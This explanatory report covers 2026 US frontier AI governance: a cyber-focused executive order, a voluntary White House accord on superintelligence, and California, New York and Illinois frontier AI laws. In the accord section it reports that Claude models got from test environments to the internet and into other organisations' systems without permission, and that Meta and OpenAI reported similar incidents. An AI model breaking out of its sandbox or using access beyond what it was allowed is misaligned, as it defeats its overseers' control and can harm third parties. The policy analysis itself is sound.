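In May 2026 the administration made its most formal attempt to set up a review of frontier models before their release. The attempt built on testing agreements CAISI had already signed with developers, and it nearly failed. By then AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to worry the Treasury Secretary, among others. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in.

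Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice.

The draft already contained a clause ruling out mandatory licensing or preclearance under its review provisions. But the fear had some basis, as even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that a voluntary programme "can certainly become a template for a mandatory scheme". They thought the security benefits were worth that risk. They also reported that Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's own movement had urged him days earlier to make testing compulsory.

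Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference. The final order gave the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in the draft. The shorter period mattered to companies releasing models quickly. Neil Chilson, who had earlier opposed Biden's reporting duties, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months.

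### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must strengthen their networks, hire cybersecurity specialists and set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials can share information on software flaws. The part about AI developers works roughly like this:

1. Officials design classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyber operations.
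2. They set a level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners.

Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to write the tests and the voluntary framework. A developer can decline to take part.

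Biden's interim threshold was based on the number of operations used in training, so it could miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. The new scope test measures abilities instead and would catch such a model, but only if the ability is in cybersecurity and the developer lets someone run the test. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check what threshold officials have set or whether they have changed it. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that this could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice and might let it extract concessions from developers.

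The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "certain tasks" in the new order as similar to ones in Biden's but does not say which. They are most likely the tasks for government, since Biden had also told agencies to try out AI for finding flaws in their software, recruit specialists and build tools for testing models for dangerous abilities. The new order has no equivalent of Biden's requirement that developers submit reports.

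The Congressional Research Service also saw a continuing shift from "AI safety", such as making models reflect human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It noted that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers stay out. It also noted that the same administration had been much more forceful in requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies deciding whether to volunteer a model for review presumably had that example in mind.

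### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a document much closer in form to the July commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

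All the companies that signed the new accord, except xAI, had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, three of the original seven signatories of those commitments, did not sign the new accord.

The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

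- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

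The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That year's incidents are an obvious source for this clause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment to the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents. The July 2023 pledge to test "system interaction and tool use" covered similar ground, but after these incidents the companies had little need to draw on it.

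The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord at first had no dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October on a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines:

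| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| By the end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The White House statement says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing people and publishing a plan.

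### How the 2026 texts differ from the pledges

| Subject | July commitments | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies and outside experts red-team major new models | Government may test a model's cyber abilities before release | Companies monitor abilities and alignment in training and use |
| Model weights | Companies protect unreleased weights | Safeguards for models that developers share with the government | No specific promise |
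| Public reports | One for each significant new model | None | None |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments, on risks and dangerous abilities | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Regular meetings of the companies on standards |
| Labels, bounties and research on bias | Included | None | None |
| Future law | Pledges last until regulations replace them | Review provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |

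The Accord is narrower than the July commitments but has stronger oversight. In 2023 nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their word, which Wang and colleagues considered the main flaw in the design. The Accord gives that job to an auditor and a board committee, but their reports stay inside the company, so the public can verify no more than it could in 2023.

The 2026 promises were also less closely tied to legislation than the July 2023 commitments, which the White House announced together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA. The 2026 signatories acknowledged that their promises might one day become law but did not present them as a step towards legislation.

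### The three state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. The law took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

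The table shows the closest precedent for each of its main provisions.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110 |
| Testing | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks | Companies' own safety policies |
| Model weights | Explain in the framework how the company secures unreleased weights | Third July pledge |
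| Publication | Publish a report with each new frontier model | Sixth July pledge |
| Regular reports to government | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The order's reporting duty and BIS's quarterly rule |
| Incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's expert report of June 2025 |

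SB 53 most clearly follows the order in its compute threshold. It covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same formula as the order. State Senator Scott Wiener had already used that formula in early 2024 in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that September. SB 53 also expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which resolves a problem the order and the BIS proposal had left open.

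The law's definition of danger also resembles the order's. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gives the same three examples, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in the same sequence. The law's definition omits bias, which the July pledge on testing included. The three shared dangers had become standard worries by 2025, so this match is weaker evidence than the match on operations.

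California's provision on weights resembles the pledges more than the order. It covers "unreleased model weights" and threats from "internal or external parties", and the companies had likewise promised to protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. The order also covered released weights and did not mention insiders. California went further than either text by requiring large developers to publish their approach to security and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its promises can be penalized. But the law sets no minimum standard of security, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

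SB 53 takes the same approach to testing. A large developer must describe how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do about one and how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not list tests the developer must run. The legislature noted in the law's findings that publishing such frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers. Many had published theirs after the 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies are therefore a better-documented source for this part of the law than the 2023 pledges, which did not commit companies to deciding in advance what level of risk was too high.

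The required report on each new model is the closest equivalent in American law to the sixth July pledge. It must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The pledge also promised a discussion of effects on society, such as fairness and bias. Biden's order did not require developers to publish anything.

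Incident reporting draws little from either the 2023 commitments or the order. The second pledge mentioned sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards, but it set no deadline and named no office to receive the reports. The order's general incident scheme covered only healthcare. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a system for reporting harmful events, along with whistleblower protections and more outside assessment. His office presented SB 53 as a response to the report.

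New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, and when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she said it built on California's framework. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has opened registration for companies covered by the act.

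Illinois went beyond both with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The July 2023 pledges called for outside experts to test models but not for company audits, and the order required neither. California's vetoed SB 1047 is a closer precedent because it would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The six companies that signed the Accord two months after the Illinois law agreed to hire auditors a year before the state's audits begin, with no penalty if they don't.

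The state laws also revive the question of whether the July commitments have expired. The expiry clause is not limited to federal regulations, so a signatory could argue that SB 53 has already replaced the pledges on model weights and public reports. That argument is much harder to make for all eight pledges, since SB 53 does not cover watermarks, bounties or research into bias. The clause is also unclear on whether the pledges expire one at a time or all together.
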